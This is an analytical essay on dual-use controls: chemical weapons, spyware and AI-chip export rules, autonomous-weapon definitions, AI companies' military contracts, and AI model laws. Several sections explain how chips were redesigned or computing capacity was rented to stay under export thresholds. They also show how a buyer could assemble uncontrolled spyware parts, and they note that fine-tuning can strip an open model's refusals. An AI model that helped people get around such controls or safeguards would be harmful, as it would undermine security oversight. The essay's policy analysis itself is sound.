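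This reply is convincing about the definition but less convincing about enforcement. All of those checks require access, which a government that wants to hide its purpose can refuse. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years, partly for fear of accusing another government and finding nothing. Members can also disagree about whether a purpose is permitted, even when the facts are clear. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia treated this as law enforcement. Members did not decide until 2021 that using such chemicals as an aerosol is not a legitimate law-enforcement purpose, and Russia voted against the decision.

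## Export controls on intrusion software and computer chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to the parts of a weapon separately, so a government can't escape the ban by keeping them apart. Export controls on software and computer chips have a similar but worse problem, because most of the parts have ordinary uses and a foreign buyer can get many of them without a licence.

### The 2013 entries on intrusion software

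The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of about 40 governments with common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Each member requires export licences for the listed items under its own law. In December 2013 the members added entries aimed at commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which its makers sold to police and intelligence agencies. A year earlier, researchers had found it being used against Bahraini activists. Joint comments by the digital-rights group EFF (2015) and others cited a wide range of evidence that exports of such technology to repressive governments had led to human rights abuses.

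The entries start from a definition of "intrusion software". Such software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The lists then control two things:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
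- "technology", which in export law means technical know-how, for developing intrusion software

The controls do not cover the intrusion software itself, according to Just Security. The negotiators wanted to reach companies that sold complete spying products, not researchers who exchange exploits. Controlling the software would also have made an activist who carried an infected laptop across a border an exporter of that software.

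Cyber policy researcher Trey Herr divides malware into three parts in *PrEP*, which helps show where the Wassenaar line falls.

| Part | What it does | Position under the 2013 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation method | Gets the code into the target, for example by email or USB stick | Controlled if specially designed to deliver intrusion software |
| Exploit | Uses a flaw to make the target do something its owner didn't intend | Not controlled, but know-how for developing it may be |
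| Payload | Achieves the attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords or deleting files | Not controlled, but know-how for developing it may be |

The 2013 entries mainly target the program that builds the malware and the console from which an operator runs it. Both stay with the attacker, and neither appears in the table. A police force that buys FinFisher needs them to manage hundreds of infected phones, but a lone researcher can test one exploit without them.

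Herr's definition of a cyber weapon requires all three parts and a destructive effect. In *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, Herr and Rosenzweig (2015) applied the framework to American export law. According to the abstract, they singled out the payload for special treatment and proposed regulating software by its effects. This makes sense because the same exploit can deliver a payload that copies a file or one that wrecks a machine. But a payload that deletes files takes a few lines of code, so a buyer could import the other two parts and write the payload at home. A control on payloads would do more against attacks on industrial equipment, where the payload requires rare engineering knowledge.

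### The researchers' objection

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed adopting the entries and requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. Security researchers and technology companies submitted hundreds of comments, most of them hostile.

Their most serious complaint was about know-how. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software. To prove that the flaw is real, she writes an exploit and explains to the company how it works. Under the entries' wording, she could have sent the exploit without a licence, but the explanation might have counted as technology for developing intrusion software. In that case, the company would have had to wait for a licence while its customers remained exposed.

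The phrase "communication with" also caused a problem for tools that defenders use. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch what it does. A sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so it fitted the description of a controlled item. The broad definition of intrusion software made every tool that handled it a candidate for control. The drafters may have seen little harm in defining it broadly because they had left intrusion software itself off the list.

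The US government never put the draft into force. According to Maurer (2016), Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote in March 2016 that the United States had asked the other Wassenaar members to eliminate the control on know-how. The members, who decide by consensus, kept the control but narrowed the entries. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2016) show that "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with". In December 2017 the members exempted know-how that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, so the Texan researcher could write to the German company. They also exempted software that only installs updates with the owner's permission.

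The US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the revised entries in an interim rule in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the bureau later made it final, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. A broad exception lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without a licence. It does not cover most sales to governments in countries of concern, or cases where the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without the owner's permission. The American rule therefore depends heavily on the buyer and the purpose, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chlorine.

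These controls have had some effect. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But a licensing rule restrains exports only as much as the licensing government wants. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists but is not a member of the arrangement, approved many exports of the Pegasus spyware that governments later used against journalists.

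A buyer can also avoid the controlled parts. An intelligence service with competent programmers could buy exploits from a broker, run its operation through ordinary remote-administration software, and write the rest itself. Nothing it bought would be specially designed to command or deliver intrusion software. The entries therefore hinder a police force that wants a finished product much more than they hinder a government that can assemble one.

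### Clusters of ordinary computers

American officials had already met the assembly problem with computers. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of high-performance computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporting a computer to China, India or Russia required a licence if it was rated above 7,000 MTOPS for a civilian buyer, or above 2,000 for a military one.

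These limits drew on Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study that found that exports of certain computer systems could not be effectively controlled. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the study concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become increasingly ineffective. It also found important national security uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 and above.

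Under this method, any threshold must be high enough that officials can control the machines above it, and low enough that the military uses they worry about require those machines. The 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, examined whether both conditions still held. If machines that officials cannot control become fast enough for those military uses, no threshold can meet both conditions.

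Through clustering, a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each well under the limit, and divide a large calculation among them. For example, eight machines rated at 1,500 MTOPS each have a combined rating of 12,000 MTOPS. If they spend 40% of their time waiting for one another's results, the cluster still achieves 7,200 MTOPS, which is above the civilian limit. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* therefore counted a cluster of workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

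GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) called the system ineffective because it focused on individual machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

Slow links between processors made clusters less useful for some calculations. Some tasks, such as trying every possible key to a code, divide into pieces that hardly interact, so slow links barely delay them. In others, such as simulating an explosion, each processor constantly needs its neighbours' results, and slow links can leave most of the cluster idle. This suggested that officials could limit the links as well as the processors.

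### The 2022 chip rule and the A800

Training a large AI model is a calculation of the second kind, spread across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled a chip only if it passed two tests. First, it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. Second, it had to reach a processing score of 4,800, where

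$$\text{score} = \text{bit length} \times \text{trillions of operations per second}$$

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion per second at 16 bits both score 4,800.

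Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992. Its links run at 600 GB/s, exactly at the threshold, so it needed a licence. About a month after the rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which has the same processor but links of 400 GB/s. The A800 met the processing threshold but not the link threshold, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia then made the H800 by cutting the links of the faster H100 from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that Nvidia designed its China-specific chips around the link threshold.

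The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit, and it limited how much data had to travel between groups of chips.

### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test. Without it, a processing limit alone would have invited the same trick as in the 1990s, with many small chips doing the work of a large one. The bureau therefore added a limit on "performance density", which it described as "designed to preempt future workarounds". The two measures are

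$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times \text{bit length}$$

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area in mm}^2}$$

TPP stands for total processing performance. *M* is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so TPP is usually the same as the 2022 score. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and its area counts only if the factory used a modern process.

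Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the new limits. A chip is controlled if it meets any one set of the criteria.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

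According to Export Compliance Daily, the second category covers chips that fell below the 2022 limits but that the Bureau of Industry and Security considered useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Under the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), companies could still send some of these chips to China if they notified the bureau first and it did not object within 25 days.

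The new rule covers the A800, whose link speed no longer matters. The chip performs 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, which is enough for the first row. Its die measures 826 mm², which gives it a performance density of 6.04 and puts it in the second row as well.

If Nvidia cut the A800's design into three smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But the density would still be 6.04, because the area shrinks with the performance, so all three would be controlled. To avoid the controls, the designer would have to bring the density below 3.2 by spreading each chip's circuits over more than 520 mm² of silicon. The three chips would then use nearly twice as much silicon as the original. The density threshold therefore makes splitting a chip more expensive but not impossible. Four chips with a TPP of 1,248 each would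 avoid the controls at any density, because the density threshold applies only above a minimum TPP. Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to workarounds that used a larger number of smaller chips.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China around the new thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. This was close to the highest performance possible for a data centre chip without triggering the controls. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would have needed a density below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, far more than a factory can normally print as one die.

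| | A100 | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | About 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Links (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | About 19.4 | About 2.9 |
| 2022 rule | Controlled | Free | Free | Free |
| 2023 rule | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Free |

With the link test gone, Nvidia could equip the H20 with links more than twice as fast as the H800's. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on processing speed, so the H20 was well suited to running models for users, though weak for training them.

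A different limit applies to chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips. They are exempt from the controls if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so the company sold a version for China with fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700.

### Redesign around the limit

The chip designers and the spyware buyers could both exploit the fact that a dangerous combination depends on several features. When a rule limits one feature, a seller can reduce it and keep or improve the others, or a buyer can get the missing part elsewhere. The rule's effect depends on how much performance is lost in the process. Cutting the speed of the A100's links by a third hurt Chinese customers, but much less than losing the chip would have. The 2023 rule had a larger effect, because the H20 has only about 15% of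 the H800's processing power.

The bureau has responded by adding features to the list. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy, agreeing to consider some much faster chips for China case by case if they stayed below set limits on both TPP and memory speed.

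Adding features closes particular gaps, but many uncontrolled chips can still be combined into a powerful computer. The 2022 rule controlled a computer only if at least one of its chips exceeded the limit, so that test did not cover a computer built from ten thousand slower chips. The same rule separately controlled the supply of parts for Chinese supercomputers, based on the computer's total capacity. A limit on total capacity is harder to get around than a limit on each chip, but it is also harder to apply, because a supplier can look up a chip's rating in the manual but may not know what else the customer has bought.

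### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. They rented capacity in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls the new rule a significant policy change.

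Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total can come from one data centre or several linked ones. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 2,400 A800s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million TPP, so a Chinese company renting a similar cluster today would exceed the threshold.

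The new rule keeps the limits on individual chips and applies them in more countries. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked recipients. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would also have controlled the weights of some AI models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

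Because the new test adds up computing power, a data centre gains nothing by replacing one large controlled chip with several smaller controlled ones. But the licence requirement still covers only chips that exceed the component-level limits, so a centre that used only slower chips would apparently be outside it.

Whether a company exceeds the threshold will also depend on which data centres count as "linked". A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, from each of three unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at all three. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Training a single model across all three would presumably make them linked, while running separate jobs at each might not.

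A data centre can also cross the threshold without receiving another chip, for example by taking on a large Chinese customer. Its operator will then need authorisation for the chips already installed. Suppliers are therefore expected to find out who the centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If a client refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use.

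## Autonomous weapons and the AI model inside them

The American chip rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres because chips in separate buildings can work on one job. Diplomats in Geneva similarly define an autonomous weapon as a set of parts that work together. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

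### What the Geneva talks count as an autonomous weapon

The group, known as the GGE on LAWS (for "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), worked from a draft that its chair revised between rounds. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with technological components. Together they must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

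A machine gun isn't an autonomous weapon, because it can't identify or select targets, and neither is software that recognises tanks in photographs, because it can't fire at them. If an engineer mounts the gun on a motorised turret, adds a camera and lets the software fire the gun, the combined system is an autonomous weapon, although the gun and the software are the same as before. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that the software need not involve AI. A turret that fired at any fast-approaching radar echo would also qualify.

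The draft's wording has become narrower in one respect. The November 2024 version covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it, while the December 2025 version requires a system to be able to identify, select and engage. If a soldier marks ten trucks as hostile and a drone chooses which of them to hit, the drone selects the target but the soldier has identified it, so the earlier wording fits this case better.

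The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the definition in paragraph 25. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had said for the record hours earlier that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that it had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't take a turret out of the definition by selling it as a surveillance device. On this reading, a turret with an automatic mode would seem to meet the definition even while its crew approves every shot.

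Paragraph 25 excludes weapons whose targets people have already chosen. In den Bosch explained that a particular formation identified by a commander is a "specific group of targets", so a missile fired at it falls outside the definition. A category such as "tanks" is not specific enough, because the weapon itself selects which tanks to attack. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels. For example, if a drone takes six hours to reach a column of army trucks, an aid convoy may be on the same road by then.

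### The American directive

In Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, the US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the operator has chosen the target or group of targets.

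| Example | Geneva definition | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gun alone | No | No |
| Target-recognition software alone | No | No |
| Drone whose pilot chooses and attacks each target | No | No |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches | Probably | Autonomous |
| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks any it finds | Yes | Autonomous |

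Meeting either definition does not make a weapon illegal. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The directive requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

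No binding rule uses the Geneva definition yet. At a Review Conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the convention, a single member can block a decision.

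Even governments that accept the definition disagree about what should follow from it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls it "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not contain. Russia sees no need for new restrictions. Existing laws of war apply in the meantime, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

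### One model and a hundred drones

Suppose an AI model can find vehicles in aerial photographs and plan routes to them. An insurance company could use it to count cars damaged in a flood. An army could connect the same model to a hundred drones, and if nobody had to approve their attacks, the army would have a hundred autonomous weapon systems. The model alone would still meet neither definition, although every drone depended on it.

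A treaty on weapons can hardly ban a model with so many civilian uses, so the treaty's rules affect the company that supplies the model only indirectly. The December draft asked governments to review any change to an autonomous weapon that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A new version of the model would presumably require such a review for all hundred drones. If the model ran on the supplier's computers, the supplier could change the behaviour of every drone overnight, and the army might not know that a review was due.

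The draft also had a paragraph under which governments were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this paragraph in the last week of the talks because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities. Even the deleted paragraph covered only whole weapons, so it would not have applied to a company that sold just the model.

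It is also difficult for outsiders to check whether a weapon meets the definition. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a person's approval, and a software update can remove that requirement. A News notes that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

### What Anthropic asked for

AI companies can also limit the use of their models by contract, regardless of what diplomats agree. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the Defense Department over two such limits. The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, already used Claude on its classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

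On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". A ship's gun with a sailor watching it is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 but might not be fully autonomous by Amodei's definition.

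Amodei thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to powering them with current AI models, which he considered too unreliable. How much a model's reliability matters depends on the rest of the weapon system. Suppose a model mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If a drone inspects 1,000 civilian vehicles and attacks whatever the model flags, it will attack ten of them. If a person checks each target and catches nine mistakes out of ten, it will attack one. The person will catch fewer mistakes if they have only the same blurred picture as the model and misread it in the same way.

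Amodei said the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". He said it had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. ExecutiveGov reports that he refused what the department called its "best and final offer".

The department has a good case. Elected officials and their commanders are responsible for how the country fights, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. A lorry manufacturer doesn't normally choose which missions an army may use its lorries for. Vague limits could also cause trouble in combat. A ship may have to shoot down a missile before a sailor can approve the shot, and its captain would not want to depend on a supplier's view of whether that was "fully autonomous".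 The department also said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, so the dispute was partly about who should have the final say.

These arguments justify choosing another supplier, which Amodei accepted was the department's right, but they do less to justify the supply-chain designation. The department's best defence of the designation is probably that other contractors could build Claude into products they sell to the department, which would then be subject to Anthropic's limits. Anthropic's weakest point is that its limit would have depended on a disputed term. But "any lawful use" would have offered little protection against the use Anthropic feared, because no American law specifically bans fully autonomous weapons.

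In late February President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products. The company received its formal designation on 4 March. Anthropic said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and that the company would challenge it in court. It also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation later in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case.

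### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract language is narrower. It says the department will not use the AI system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" when a law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This sentence seems to forbid nothing where no rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment.

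OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published clause gives the date of Directive 3000.09 only in a sentence about testing. Holding the contract to today's policy also would not help much if that policy already permits the weapons in question.

Besides the contract, the company relies on its own safety filters and on staff with security clearances, who monitor the work. The department can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, meaning over a network from a data centre. The company's most specific argument is that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning that the model would have to run on the weapon itself or on a computer close to it.

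### What a network link rules out

A weapon that can reach its AI model only over a network stops working properly when it loses the connection, unless it has received its instructions in advance. This is a serious handicap, because armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams communications.

The link also causes delay. A request and its reply take about half a second to travel through a high-orbit communications satellite. If the model needs another two and a half seconds to answer, an incoming missile flying at 300 metres a second will have covered 900 metres in the three seconds. That delay would make a remote model a poor choice for a ship's last line of defence, but it would hardly affect a drone circling over a parked radar vehicle.

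Cloud deployment also lets OpenAI see requests and cut off access, which it could not do with a copy of the model on a drone. This is probably the best argument for cloud deployment. But the filters can check only what reaches the model, and a request to find the military vehicles in a photograph looks much the same whether the answer goes into an intelligence report or straight to a drone. To tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would need to know what system receives the answer.

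A network link therefore does not prevent a fully autonomous attack. A drone could send pictures to a data centre, receive a target's coordinates and strike without anyone approving the decision. Pilots already fly armed drones over satellite links from thousands of kilometres away, and software could send the same commands. OpenAI's claim is right for weapons that must fight without a connection or react in a fraction of a second, but too strong as a general rule.

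The department could also use a cloud model before launch. The model might choose twenty targets from satellite pictures and pass the list to missiles that need no connection in flight. Or engineers could use it to label training images for a smaller recognition program that runs on the drone. In the second case, the cloud model helps build the weapon but takes no part in the attack, so neither the Geneva definition nor a ban on "directing" weapons would cover it.

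### Whether a remote model is part of the weapon

The Geneva definition does not require the parts to be in one place. During the September talks, New Zealand said the important point was that the weapons and technological components "operate together" to identify, select and engage targets. Another delegation wanted to add similar words to the text, according to a United Nations transcript. The US military's dictionary defines a weapon system more broadly, as including the equipment, personnel and services it needs to function, and a model in a data centre could be one of those services.

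A practical test is whether the drone can still choose a target after someone disconnects the model. If it can't, the model was performing part of the weapon's function and belongs to the system, however far away it is. The same model can simultaneously be part of one customer's weapon system and another customer's translation service.

If a person reads the model's output and decides whether to attack, that output is advice, and the weapon is not autonomous under either definition. But an officer who has ten seconds to approve each of several hundred suggestions may do little more than press a button. The December draft called for governments to reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but it did not specify how much thought a person must give a target for the approval to count as intervention.

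## AI models and AI systems in law

A drone and the remote model that picks its targets may have different owners, and an AI law must specify which duties each owner has. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. American rules have mostly focused on models and the companies that train them.

### The EU AI Act's rules for models

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, calls models "essential components of AI systems" that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, covered only systems. Legislators added duties for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and companies began building many products on a few models.

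The main argument for the change was that a model's developer is better placed to find and fix its faults than the organizations that build on it. If a bank, a school and a hospital all use the same model, each can test its own product, but all three inherit the model's flaws and none of them controls its training. The Act therefore puts duties on the developer of any "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own systems. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

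A model falls into this stricter group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, taking into account its benchmark results, its number of users and the tools it has access to. The capability standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

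### What 10²⁵ FLOP measures

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 consists of about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights afterwards.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
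|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

In DeepSeek's published tests, V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, although it took less than a tenth of the computation to train. The compute-based presumption would have covered Llama 3.1 but not V3. Training compute is still useful for initial screening because developers know it early.

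The count of training compute includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) but excludes the computing power used to run the model and any tools the model can use. A model with a web browser and a thousand attempts at a task therefore has the same training compute as one that answers a single question in a chat window.

### How the Code of Practice brings the system back in

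Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most large American developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. The chapter applies only to models, but signatories must consider, as far as they can foresee them, the software others may build around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

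The code lists sources of risk that have little to do with the weights, including access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Evaluators must also test the model with scaffolding and tools like those they expect it to be used with. For example, a developer whose model writes working exploits could offer it through a filtered chat window, connect it to the internet as an agent, or publish its weights. Each option would need a different risk assessment, even though the model's training compute would be the same.

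This partly avoids what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call an "abstraction error", examining one component in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. They also want auditors to examine a company's hardware, security and management, partly because a model can cause harm without ever leaving the company. However, an assessment that depends on so many changeable parts can become misleading within days or weeks. A compute figure is much less informative but hardly changes after training.

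### Rules that follow the use

The Act's "high-risk" rules instead apply to a system because of its intended purpose, and the list of purposes includes sorting job applications, grading exams and assessing people's creditworthiness. There is no compute threshold, so a simple program with a few thousand parameters can be high-risk. The same large model might summarise hotel reviews for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and only the second system would be high-risk. A company that converts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of the system's provider.

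Regulating AI systems by their intended purpose works well for uses that companies declare. It would do little to stop a criminal from using a general chat service to plan a cyberattack, because the service's intended purpose is harmless and the criminal won't declare the harmful use. The rules on models are better suited to that problem, because they require the developer to look for dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them.

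### The American definition that disregarded safeguards

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to do these things, and it applied even if the developer supplied the model with safeguards.

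The drafters had good reason to ignore safeguards. A developer can switch off a filter, someone who steals the weights need not copy the filter, and anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. But the definition applied equally to models with strong safeguards and models with none, so a developer could not avoid it by adding better safeguards.

Executive Order 14110 placed a mild duty on developers, who had to tell the US government about their training plans, security measures and test results. Until officials wrote a technical definition, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

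### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would replace most of those definitions with California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

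| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Compute line for their models | 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same (100 people in the 2025 bill) |
| Harm done with other software | Excluded unless the model "materially" contributed | Follows California |
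| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both laws regulate companies and use a model to determine which companies are covered. The main duty is to publish and follow a safety framework. The compute threshold determines which companies must have a framework, but each company chooses its own capability thresholds and so decides what counts as dangerous.

The exclusion for other software addresses a common situation. For example, criminals might use a frontier model to polish the wording of an email and then shut down a hospital group with ransomware they bought elsewhere. They could have written the email themselves, so the model's contribution was probably not material. It probably would be material if the model had found the flaw that let them in. Neither law sets a percentage for how much a model must contribute. Under the 2025 New York bill, the test would instead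 have been whether the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented what the criminals did.

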